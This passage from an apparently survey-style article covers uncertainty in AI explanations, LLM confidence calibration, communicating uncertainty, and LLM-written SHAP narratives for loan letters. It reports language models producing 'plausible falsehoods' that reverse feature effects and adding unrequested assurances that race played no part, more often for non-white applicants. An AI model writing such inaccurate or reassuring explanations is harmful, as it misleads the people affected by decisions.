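Slack and colleagues tested the ranges by calculating them from 100 copies and checking whether they contained the values found with 10,000. On the German credit data, BayesLIME's 95% ranges contained those values 96.9% of the time and BayesSHAP's 89.6%. Across all their datasets, the figures were between 91% and 97% for BayesLIME and between 88% and 98% for BayesSHAP, so BayesSHAP's ranges were sometimes too narrow.

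These ranges cover only the error from using a limited number of copies. Slack and colleagues proved that the ranges shrink to zero as the number of copies grows, even if a straight line fits the model poorly. The methods measure that misfit separately, through the error term, so a lender that reported only the ranges could seem very sure of a poor explanation.

The ranges also don't cover the uncertainty from retraining. LIME can change the two debt figures separately, so with enough copies BayesLIME would correctly show that one model relies on declared debt and the other on the agency's figure. Its ranges would be narrow for both models and wouldn't reflect that retraining could reverse the result. BayesSHAP's ranges likewise don't cover the choice of baseline.

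To account for variation from retraining, the lender would have to train several models and explain each one. Sokol and colleagues complain that existing measures of explanation uncertainty fail to separate variation in the model from variation introduced by the explanation method. Explaining each model several times would help to separate the two, because any differences between explanations of the same model must come from the method.

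### Finding a change that makes the model more certain

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, ask what small change to an input would make a model more certain. Their method, CLUE (counterfactual latent uncertainty explanations), uses a variational autoencoder, as REVISE and C-CHVAE do, to keep the changed input realistic. CLUE searches for the code z that minimises

uncertainty of the model on x(z) + distance between x(z) and the original input

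where x(z) is the input reconstructed from the code. The search has four steps:

1. Compress the original application into a code.
2. Reconstruct an application from the code, and calculate the model's uncertainty about it and its distance from the original.
3. Adjust the code in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat until the total stops falling by much.
4. Show how the final application differs from the original.

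An ordinary counterfactual changes the decision, but CLUE only has to reduce the model's uncertainty. For an applicant with a score of 0, a higher income would make the model more confident of repayment, and another missed payment would make it more confident of default. CLUE could return either change, so its output should not be used as advice. The method has an optional penalty for changing the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues switched it off in their main experiments. CLUE also returns only one of several possible changes, and *δ-CLUE* (2021) extends it to produce a varied set.

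Antorán and colleagues tested whether CLUE helped people predict when a model would be uncertain. They showed machine-learning students a case the model was uncertain about and a similar one it was certain about, then asked whether it would be certain about a third. There were four groups of ten students, and each student answered 18 questions. Students whose certain example came from CLUE were right 82% of the time, compared with 62% for examples chosen by people, 62% for random examples and 53% for examples from a linear approximation. The groups were small, and the significance tests assume independent answers, although each student gave 18 of them.

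CLUE's main weakness is its dependence on the autoencoder. With a weak autoencoder, just compressing and reconstructing an image of a digit made the model much more certain about it. CLUE then highlights details the autoencoder failed to reproduce, even if they have nothing to do with the model's uncertainty. The method also gives no range for its answer, so a user cannot tell whether a retrained model would produce a different answer.

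### Dividing uncertainty among the features

Uncertainty attribution gives each feature a share of the model's uncertainty instead of a share of its output. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024) measure uncertainty as the variance of an ensemble's predictions. They calculate an ordinary attribution for each model and then the covariance matrix of these attributions across the ensemble, which has an entry for every pair of features. If each model's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries add up to the variance of the predictions.

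Applied to the two models that put all the weight on one debt figure, the method gives the following table.

| | Declared debt | Agency's debt figure |
|---|---|---|
| Declared debt | +0.16 | −0.16 |
| Agency's debt figure | −0.16 | +0.16 |

The sum is zero, which is correct because the two predictions are identical. But a table for hundreds of features is hard to read, so Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. One keeps only the diagonal, which here gives each debt figure an uncertainty of 0.16 even though the prediction has none. The other adds up each column and gives zero for both debt figures. The diagonal shows how much each attribution varies, so in this case it measures uncertainty in the explanation.

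The predictions of the two models that differ only in the constant have a variance of 0.36, all of which comes from the constant. A list that covered only the features would contain all zeros, so the lender would have to include the constant to explain the disagreement.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents egRUE, a method that needs only one model. It tries to reconstruct the input from the model's internal code, multiplies each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's importance to the prediction, and adds the results to get the uncertainty. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the patient's "yes" to a question about smoking. An oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much the patient smoked. The attribution had pointed to useful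 information to collect, but explanations of this kind sometimes also raised experts' confidence in wrong predictions.

egRUE assumes that a model predicts badly when it reconstructs badly. This makes sense for unfamiliar inputs, but an applicant with very common figures could be easy to reconstruct and still have a 50% chance of repaying. The method could therefore miss much of the aleatoric uncertainty.

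### Testing uncertainty attributions

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) used eight metrics to compare versions of Bley and colleagues' method on wine-quality data and images of handwritten digits. To get an ensemble with little computation, they randomly switched off parts of a single network. The table shows some of the wine results for three ways of calculating the underlying attributions. LIME and this version of SHAP use random sampling, but Integrated Gradients does not.

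| Metric | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar ranking of features when repeated (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| A feature rises in the ranking when given an extreme value (higher is better) | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
| Little change for similar inputs (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Uncertainty falls when top features are replaced (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |

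Schiller and colleagues expected SHAP and LIME to do badly because sampling makes their attributions vary even when the models agree, and the method wrongly treats this variation as uncertainty in the prediction. Two of the metrics in the table showed the problem clearly, and a third barely showed it. On the fourth, SHAP scored best of the three, so a researcher who used that metric alone would have chosen a method that ranked the features almost at random.

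The metrics also behaved differently on the two datasets. The digit results were almost perfectly repeatable, but inverting the colours of small patches tended to lower those patches in the uncertainty ranking instead of raising them. Two kinds of metric for whether added uncertainty reaches the right features were almost uncorrelated. Schiller and colleagues take this to mean that the two kinds capture different aspects, but it may also be that one of them doesn't measure what it should.

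The case for using several metrics is convincing. But Schiller and colleagues tested only two datasets, and they used the diagonal summary, which can show uncertainty where the prediction has none. None of their metrics measured whether the attributions helped anyone.

### Using uncertainty to choose counterfactuals

Predictions are least certain for counterfactuals at the decision boundary, such as an income of 52 for the refused applicant, which gives a 50% chance of repaying. Sokol and colleagues propose searching for counterfactuals whose predictions have low uncertainty. In their framework, low epistemic uncertainty makes a counterfactual plausible, because the training data include similar cases, and low aleatoric uncertainty keeps it away from regions where the classes overlap. If both are low in the surrounding area, the counterfactual should also be more likely to remain valid after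 retraining.

Their search changes the input step by step to raise the probability of the desired outcome while keeping epistemic uncertainty low nearby. Once the probability passes 50%, the search also reduces aleatoric uncertainty. One version relies on uncertainty alone, and another adds a penalty for distance from the original input.

They compared both versions with Growing Spheres, DiCE, FACE and CLUE on nine datasets, using ensembles of 20 neural networks and six metrics. The version without distance scored well on validity and on how clearly its counterfactuals belonged to the new class, but it changed the inputs a lot, gave less consistent answers for similar people and scored poorly on plausibility. Adding distance improved these three results, lowered the first two scores somewhat, and made the method competitive with the others overall. Uncertainty can therefore replace some of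 the separate requirements for a good counterfactual, but the lender still has to choose a distance measure.

The approach also depends on the models in the ensemble disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. If they agree about a region where they have no data, as Young shows can happen, the search may treat an implausible application as a safe choice. The experiments left out all non-continuous features, so they do not show how the method would handle a yes-or-no question on an application form.

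### Mistaking one uncertainty for another

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that plots a model's average prediction for each value of a feature, using records similar to the case being explained. A shaded band shows the standard deviation of the predictions around that average. Kleinau and colleagues state that the band does not show the model's uncertainty about an individual prediction.

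A FINCH plot of the lender's scores against income could have a wide band at an income of 40, because applicants with that income have different debts and payment records. The lender's formula would still give each of them an exact score. The wide band would reflect uncertainty only in the explanation, because the curve is a poor guide to any one applicant's score.

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts. All of them eventually understood the band, but the term "uncertainty" caused confusion at first, and one participant took it to mean the model's uncertainty about its prediction. Such a small sample gives little evidence of how common the mistake is, but a loan applicant without the experts' experience would have even less reason to guess that a shaded band labelled "uncertainty" described the explanation.

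## Telling people how uncertain an AI system is

A lender that has measured its model's uncertainty still has to decide whether to tell anyone. The usual argument for doing so is that people who know how uncertain an AI system is will know when to rely on it, and will therefore make better decisions. The argument has three premises:

- The stated figure is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right.
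- Readers take the figure to mean what the lender meant by it.
- Readers then act on it well.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold.

### Calibration and discrimination

To check calibration, a lender can group past borrowers by the chance of repayment its model gave them, then see what share of each group repaid.

| Stated chance of repaying | Borrowers | Share who repaid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
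| 60% | 500 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 15 points |

The model is calibrated for the first group and overconfident for the other two. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 percentage points.

A calibrated figure can still be useless for telling good risks from bad ones. Of these borrowers, 67% repaid, so a lender that gave everyone a 67% chance of repaying would have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing between any of them. Researchers call the ability to tell good risks from bad ones discrimination (in a sense unrelated to unfair treatment). They often measure it by the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who repaid had a higher figure than a randomly chosen borrower who did not,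 with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and the model in the table scores 0.59.

The lender cannot check the 35% it gave the refused applicant in this way, because it has no repayment records for people it refused.

### How well language models state their confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all question sets, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time.

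The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which the average doesn't show. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The models' figures were most misleading on hard questions, where a warning is most useful. In one test, the models estimated the age at which a person would die and the probability that this estimate was within a given margin. For a margin of one year, they gave a probability of 34.2% on average, but the true figure according to life tables was 9.6%.

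Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on this test than ordinary chat models. They stated 53.5% on average when the true figure was 54.2%, while chat models stated 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%.

Some newer models do well. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse.

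One volunteer, given a minute per question, scored 0.105, but a single person's result is weak evidence about people in general. The Brier score measures more than calibration. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores worse than Claude Opus 4.6, partly because Claude answers more questions correctly.

Other research asks what the stated figure responds to, if not only to the chance of being right:

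- **Whose answer it is.** Models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in one presented as the user's, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). The extra confidence made their calibration worse.
- **Whether the model will answer at all.** *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would decline to answer than whether its answer was correct.
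- **The setting.** Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss. Calibration varied drastically from one role to another.
- **Which model it is.** On a task about guessing an author's age, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that stated confidence gave no useful indication of correctness in five of six leading models. The average level of confidence differed reliably between models, so the figure mostly showed which model had produced it.

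*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold set under one prompt may not hold under another. A company that uses a threshold, such as sending every answer below 80% confidence to a human, therefore has to test it with the prompt it will use in practice.

Training can improve a model's confidence estimates, but perhaps only for questions similar to the training data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On such questions, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that makes the same mistake every time would assign high confidence to it.

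Models may contain better information about their accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this signal substantially reduced calibration error. This requires access to a model's internals, which companies that rent a model usually lack.

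### Percentages, ranges, sets and words

Suppose that the 35% is calibrated. The lender could express it in several ways.

| Format | What the lender might write | A possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "You have a 35% chance of repaying." | It may look more exact than it is |
| Frequency | "Of 100 applicants like you, 35 would repay." | The reader may ask who counts as similar |
| Range | "Your chance is between 25% and 45%." | The reader may not know what the range covers |
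| Set of outcomes | "You will either repay or default." | With two outcomes, it says almost nothing |
| Words | "You are unlikely to repay." | Readers attach different probabilities to the word |

There is strong evidence against using words to communicate uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The interpretation also depends on the subject. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even when the two conditions were equally common. People also use uncertain language to be polite. "You might have misunderstood" can mean that someone certainly did, so a reader may take "might" as politeness when a model uses it to express uncertainty.

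Numbers have these problems too. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat round numbers as approximate and others as exact, so "52%" suggests a precision that "50%" does not. People who are less comfortable with numbers may misinterpret both. Studies tend to find that speakers prefer to express uncertainty in words, while listeners prefer to receive it in numbers. Ulmer and colleagues favour words where precision isn't essential, because vague wording shows that the estimate is vague. This is reasonable for a model's estimate of its own reliability, but for a loan the range from 17% to 89% seems too wide.

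Frequencies may be easier to use than percentages. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment by Shiye Cao and colleagues. Expressing the model's uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the model, and made them less inclined to favour advice that confirmed their own view.

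An AI system can show its uncertainty by giving a set of possible outcomes, constructed so that such sets contain the true outcome a certain share of the time, say 90%. This suits problems with many possible answers. A doctor who sees three diagnoses instead of one learns which alternatives are still open, and a longer list indicates more uncertainty. But the list alone does not show which diagnosis is most likely, and the 90% is an average across cases, not the probability that a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis.

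Ranges caused serious trouble in Rollwagen and colleagues' own study, published in October 2026. They showed forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences to 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who plan shifts. A line showed the most likely value, and a shaded band around it showed a 95% prediction interval, a range intended to contain the true value 95% of the time.

The staff read the forecasts well but had trouble judging their uncertainty. On a scale where 1 means naming exactly the right days, they averaged 0.94 when picking out the days on which the shift plan needed changing, but only 0.38 for the days with the most certain forecasts and 0.31 for the least certain. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its widest or narrowest part. The mistake persisted among people who had read the software's note that a wider band meant more uncertainty.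 In some earlier studies, people understood such intervals without any explanation, so the difficulty may depend on the audience and the chart.

### What readers think a language model knows

Most answers from language models come without a numerical confidence estimate, so readers have to judge the model's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers do this. They showed 301 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct.

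The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' calibration error and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between their AUCs, which measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
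|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
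| Readers, wording matched to confidence | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models had useful information about which were which. For GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, readers also greatly overestimated how often the answers were right. Part of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. This lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 63% on the full set to 55%, so a reader with a realistic idea of its usual performance would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

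In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty and with length. But longer explanations did not make readers better at recognising right answers. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, not a meaningful difference.

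The results for matched wording come from this second experiment, but no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. Each explanation style appeared about equally often for each question. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, for example where GPT-3.5 had written "I am not sure" and its internal confidence was 65% or less. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new readers. Averaged over every cut-off they tried, GPT-3.5's readers still did better than with ordinary explanations, with a calibration error of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649. Readers might also learn to pay more attention to a system's wording if it always matched the system's confidence.

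These models are old, and the tests of newer ones described above measured the models' outputs, not what readers concluded from them. The better figures from Claude Opus 4.6 therefore do not show that readers can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The matched wording also relied on internal probabilities, which the providers of many commercial models do not disclose. A company that used a model's stated confidence instead would pass on any errors in it.

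### Acting on the figure

People can recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the model's wording to its confidence did not make participants' answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to their lack of specialist knowledge. An expert, or someone who could pass the question to an expert, might have benefited more from the matched wording.

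A figure also changes a decision only if it crosses the point at which another action becomes better. Suppose a lender earns 10 on each loan that is repaid and loses 40 on each default. It should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 80%, so learning that an applicant's chance is 35% rather than 25% makes no difference. Poor calibration, however, can lose the lender money. In the table of 1,000 borrowers, the group with a stated chance of 80% repaid 70% of the time. The lender would expect to break even on them but would lose an average of 5 per loan (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40).

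People respond to stated confidence. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people judged loan applications, most of them with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often when its stated confidence was high, and found those decisions less mentally demanding. But although the study balanced high and low confidence, more of the correct predictions had low confidence than high, which implies that the high-confidence predictions were right less often. Participants were also told that the AI was 83% accurate, but it was right in only 63% of the cases they judged. They understood the figures well enough and acted on them, even though the figures were a poor guide to these cases.

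Cau and Spano also cite an earlier experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues, in which people trusted an AI more when its confidence was higher. Zhang's team found no evidence that seeing the confidence scores made people's decisions more accurate.

### When showing uncertainty makes people less sure

The hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7 after using each version of the forecasts. Confidence averaged 5.00 without the uncertainty band, 3.94 with it, and 4.44 with a third version that added a comparison of past forecasts with what had happened. Confidence differed significantly across the three versions, F(2, 21.36) = 5.68, p = .011, but the only significant difference between any two was between no band and the plain band (p = .006).

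Lower confidence can be appropriate. A planner who treats an uncertain forecast as certain should become less sure, and may then arrange extra cover. One participant said they would do this if uncertainty about absences were high. Rollwagen and colleagues also mention a small study by Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which information about uncertainty led people to think more analytically and rely less on the AI. But the aim is to lower confidence only on days when the forecast is uncertain.

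The nurse-scheduling study could not test this directly, because participants gave one confidence rating per version rather than one per day. The evidence still suggests confusion, since people who could not identify the uncertain days are unlikely to have become less confident about those days in particular. Several participants did not see the use of the information, and one asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Confidence was also not significantly related to performance on the questions common to all three versions (p = .232), and that performance hardly changed.

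Participants may also have felt less confident because they had just struggled with the two questions about uncertainty. They found these questions very hard, and only the versions with a band included them. The researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study did not test how staff would respond to intervals that had proved reliable on their own ward. It also had only 16 participants, all from one hospital. These limits make it better evidence that bands can mislead than that showing uncertainty generally undermines confidence.

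Rollwagen and colleagues recommend replacing the bands with simpler warnings and attaching a suggested action, such as planning extra staff when uncertainty passes a threshold. This would help people decide what to do, but the designer would then decide how much uncertainty justifies the cost of another nurse.

### Explaining why a model is confident

Nine of the 16 participants wanted more explanation of the forecasts, and one wondered why the system could predict absences precisely on some days but not others. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for answering such questions. It searches for the closest input that raises or lowers the model's confidence past a chosen level without changing its prediction, whereas CLUE may also change the prediction.

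In one example, a model predicts with 91.5% confidence that a divorced or widowed person earns less than $50,000. If the person were married, the prediction would be the same but the confidence would fall to 43.6%. This explanation is a counterfactual about the confidence and a semifactual about the prediction.

Their measure of confidence is the difference between the probabilities of the two outcomes. For the refused loan applicant, the model gives a 64.6% chance of default and a 35.4% chance of repayment, so its confidence is 29%. With a second missed payment, the confidence would rise to 60%. A reader could easily take "29% confident" to mean that the prediction of default has a 29% chance of being right, when the model's estimate of that chance is 64.6%. Reporting the probability of default instead would avoid this misunderstanding.

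Le and colleagues tested the explanations on 180 people. Half saw a model that predicted income, and half saw one that predicted whether employees would leave their jobs. One group in each half saw no explanations, another saw counterfactuals in a table, and a third saw a graph of how confidence changed with one feature. In each of ten tasks, participants chose which of three people the model would be most confident about. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and saying there was not enough information scored 0.

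Both kinds of explanation significantly improved participants' scores for both models, and neither was significantly better than the other. Higher scores are stronger evidence of understanding than satisfaction ratings, but the task was fairly easy for anyone with an explanation. In the published example, the three people differ only in marital status, and the explanation shows how marital status affects confidence. The models were logistic regressions, in which changing a feature moves the model's score by the same amount for everyone, so participants could apply what they saw in one case to the next. With a model whose features interact, the same reasoning could give the wrong answer.

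The explanations also increased participants' trust in both models, which is an improvement only if the models deserved the extra trust. Le and colleagues did not test whether participants could spot wrong predictions or whether they made better decisions, and they leave the effect on decisions to future studies.

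## Putting a computed explanation into words

A lender that refuses an application usually has to send a letter, and few applicants could make much of a table of SHAP values. The lender needs to turn the table into sentences. Since another method has already computed the explanation, the lender can check the sentences against it. (No such table exists when a language model explains its own answer.)

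### Reiter's four challenges

Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, first set out what makes this difficult. Saeed and Omlin later restated the four challenges as open problems:

- Evaluation: can researchers find out whether a text helps people, for example to spot an AI's mistakes, just by asking them to read and rate it?
- Vague language: how can a text use natural phrases such as "a minor amount" without readers taking them the wrong way?
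- Narrative: how can a text present a calculation that combines many numbers as a story, with its points linked by words like "because" and "although"?
- Data quality: how can a text warn readers that an output is less reliable because of the training data, or because some of the input is missing or wrong?

Reiter illustrates the narrative challenge with a calculator that gives John, a 67-year-old smoker, a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. The most accurate account would list John's details and the result. Reiter thinks people would better understand a sentence saying that John has smoked a pack a day for 50 years and so may develop lung cancer, despite having no family history of it. Reiter admits that this describes the calculator less accurately, because it does not sort the details into good and bad. The sentence also replaces 6% with "may", which readers could take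 to mean a wide range of probabilities.

Language models have helped most with the narrative challenge. Reiter called for new algorithms to link facts into a story, and a general-purpose model can now do this from a prompt. Language models have also made it easier to check whether a text matches the numbers, which is one part of evaluation. They have helped much less with vague language and data quality.

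### Correct numbers that mislead

For the refused applicant, with shares measured from zero, the lender could write:

> Your application scored −0.6, and we approve applications that score at least 0. Every application starts at −1.0. Your income of 40,000 added 2.0. Your missed payment and your debt of 20,000 each subtracted 0.8.

This is dull, but every statement in it comes from the formula. Small changes can make it misleading while leaving all the numbers correct.

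Suppose the letter read, "Your debt of 20,000 led you to miss a payment, and together they subtracted 1.6." The formula only adds two separate terms and doesn't include one causing the other. The applicant might expect paying off the debt to raise the score by 1.6, but the score would rise by only 0.8.

The lender could also write, "Your debt slightly lowered your score, by 0.8." That is small compared with the 2.0 from income, but it is more than the 0.6 the applicant was short, so clearing the debt would bring approval. "Slightly" suggests that it would hardly matter. Reiter's example of a vague phrase, "minor amounts" of water in a report on an oil well, works because the engineers who read such reports know what counts as minor, whereas a loan applicant has no such standard for judging a change in score.

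The lender might also add a reason: "Your missed payment subtracted 0.8, because people who miss payments often have unstable jobs." The reason may be true in general, but the formula has no information about jobs.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, call such added reasons "assumptions". They request them in their prompt because a text that explains why a feature might matter is easier to follow than a bare summary. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) similarly lists cause and effect as a defining property of narrative explanations. Readers may, however, mistake this general knowledge for the model's reasoning. The lender could reduce this risk by stating that the added reason is background and not part of the formula.

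### From a table to a paragraph

Most systems that use a language model to narrate SHAP values work in roughly this way:

1. Compute the SHAP values, sort them by size regardless of sign, and keep the top three or four.
2. Write a prompt that describes the data, the prediction and what a SHAP value means.
3. Add a table with each feature's name, value, average and SHAP value, along with the model's predicted probability.
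4. Add rules, such as to make the order and direction of the features clear, to avoid lists and to stay within ten sentences.
5. Have the language model write the text.

Step 1 keeps the text short, but the shares it mentions no longer add up to the output.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced XAIstories, a system of this kind that used GPT-4. Its prompt asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction. This wording encourages convincing text, and the SHAP table keeps that text faithful.

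*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) lets users set the style by writing a few sample paragraphs for the language model to imitate. Without samples, the texts scored the maximum of 4 for accuracy but were long and did not match the desired style. With one to five handwritten samples, they matched the style much better, but accuracy fell to between 3.1 and 3.3. Combining one handwritten sample with one or three generated samples that had passed the system's own checks raised accuracy to 3.8.

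### Checking the text against the numbers

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues check a text in two stages. A language model without access to the SHAP values extracts the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each feature. An ordinary program then compares these with the original table.

To test the check, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues generated 60 texts from tables in which they had shuffled the SHAP values. The check flagged all 60, and it wrongly flagged one of 53 correct texts written by people. But shuffling puts at least two features in the wrong place, so the test does not show how often the check would miss a text with only one error.

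He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, check a language model's text for errors and send any they find back to the model, which rewrites the text. Of the 100 initial texts, 30 contained errors. After two rounds of revision by Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three did. This is a large improvement, though they deliberately started from the worst of four sets of texts. The same check guided the revisions and counted the remaining errors, so a text would be counted as correct if the check missed its errors.

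He and Martens also added a language model that suggested ways to make the text flow better. This undid most of the gain, leaving 28 faulty texts in one version of the system and 25 in another. Some suggestions grouped similar features, which changed their order of importance, and others reversed a feature's effect to fit common sense.

The check would pass two of the three misleading loan letters, the one with the implied cause and the one with the added reason, because their ranks, directions and values are correct. He and Martens found that vague words such as "slightly" and "minor" made it hard to tell which feature a text presented as more important, so the check sometimes reported errors in texts that were arguably correct. Explingo's automatic grader gave one set of texts zero for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect the cause was phrases like "larger file size", which the grader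 could not verify without data on typical sizes.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity rose for 42 of 47 reasons that they had altered by hand to make less sense. It did not rise reliably when a language model had to justify a table with reversed effects, probably because the model wrote reasons that sounded sensible anyway.

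*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) criticises current systems for barely separating choosing evidence from framing, wording and validating it. For a model with three features, the lender could avoid most of these problems with a fixed template like the plain letter above. A language model is more useful when there are many features and the important ones differ from case to case.

### How often the text gets the direction wrong

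In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, including 100 refusals from the German credit data. Each text had to cover the three features with the largest SHAP values. They used a similar two-stage check, examined 100 of its extractions by hand, and found 94 fully correct.

| Language model | Values correct | Order correct | Direction correct | Direction correct, credit refusals only |
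|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 90.6% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 80.5% | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 72.8% | 76.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 60.5% |

The two most expensive models did best, but even at Claude's 1.4% error rate, about one text in 24 could give the wrong direction for at least one of its three features.

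In 86% of the direction errors, the text gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call an error that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values a "plausible falsehood". In the loan example, a debt of 20 adds 0.2 when measured from the average applicant, who owes 25. A text based on those shares that blamed the refusal on debt would be wrong, but few readers would doubt it. (Measured from zero, debt does lower the score, so the letter also has to make the baseline clear.)

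In these errors, language models tend to follow common sense rather than the computed explanation. In the German credit data, the predictive model often counted a "critical" credit history in an applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described this correctly. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the direction of the effects in their tables, four language models still gave the original direction for between 15% and 31% of the features. If a lender's model rewards a troubled credit history, an explanation should expose that fault, but a text that follows common sense would hide it.

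The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In data on employees, one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini nearly always presented it as a drawback. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model described the direction of the most important feature's effect correctly for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such differences in accuracy, but when the prompt disclosed race, 38% of rejected non-white law school applicants and 12% of white ones received letters with an assurance that race or gender had played no part. The letters were limited to 250 words, and those with an assurance mentioned 11% of the less important features, compared with 24% for those without one. Removing race and gender from the prompt almost eliminated the assurances, but it would not prevent plausible falsehoods,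 which come from the other features.

### What readers gain from the words

More than 90% of the general audience surveyed by Martens and colleagues found the SHAP stories convincing. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), 128 participants saw charts from five explanation methods with and without text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. Participants who had seen the fewest such explanations before gained the most. The experiment did not test participants' actual understanding.

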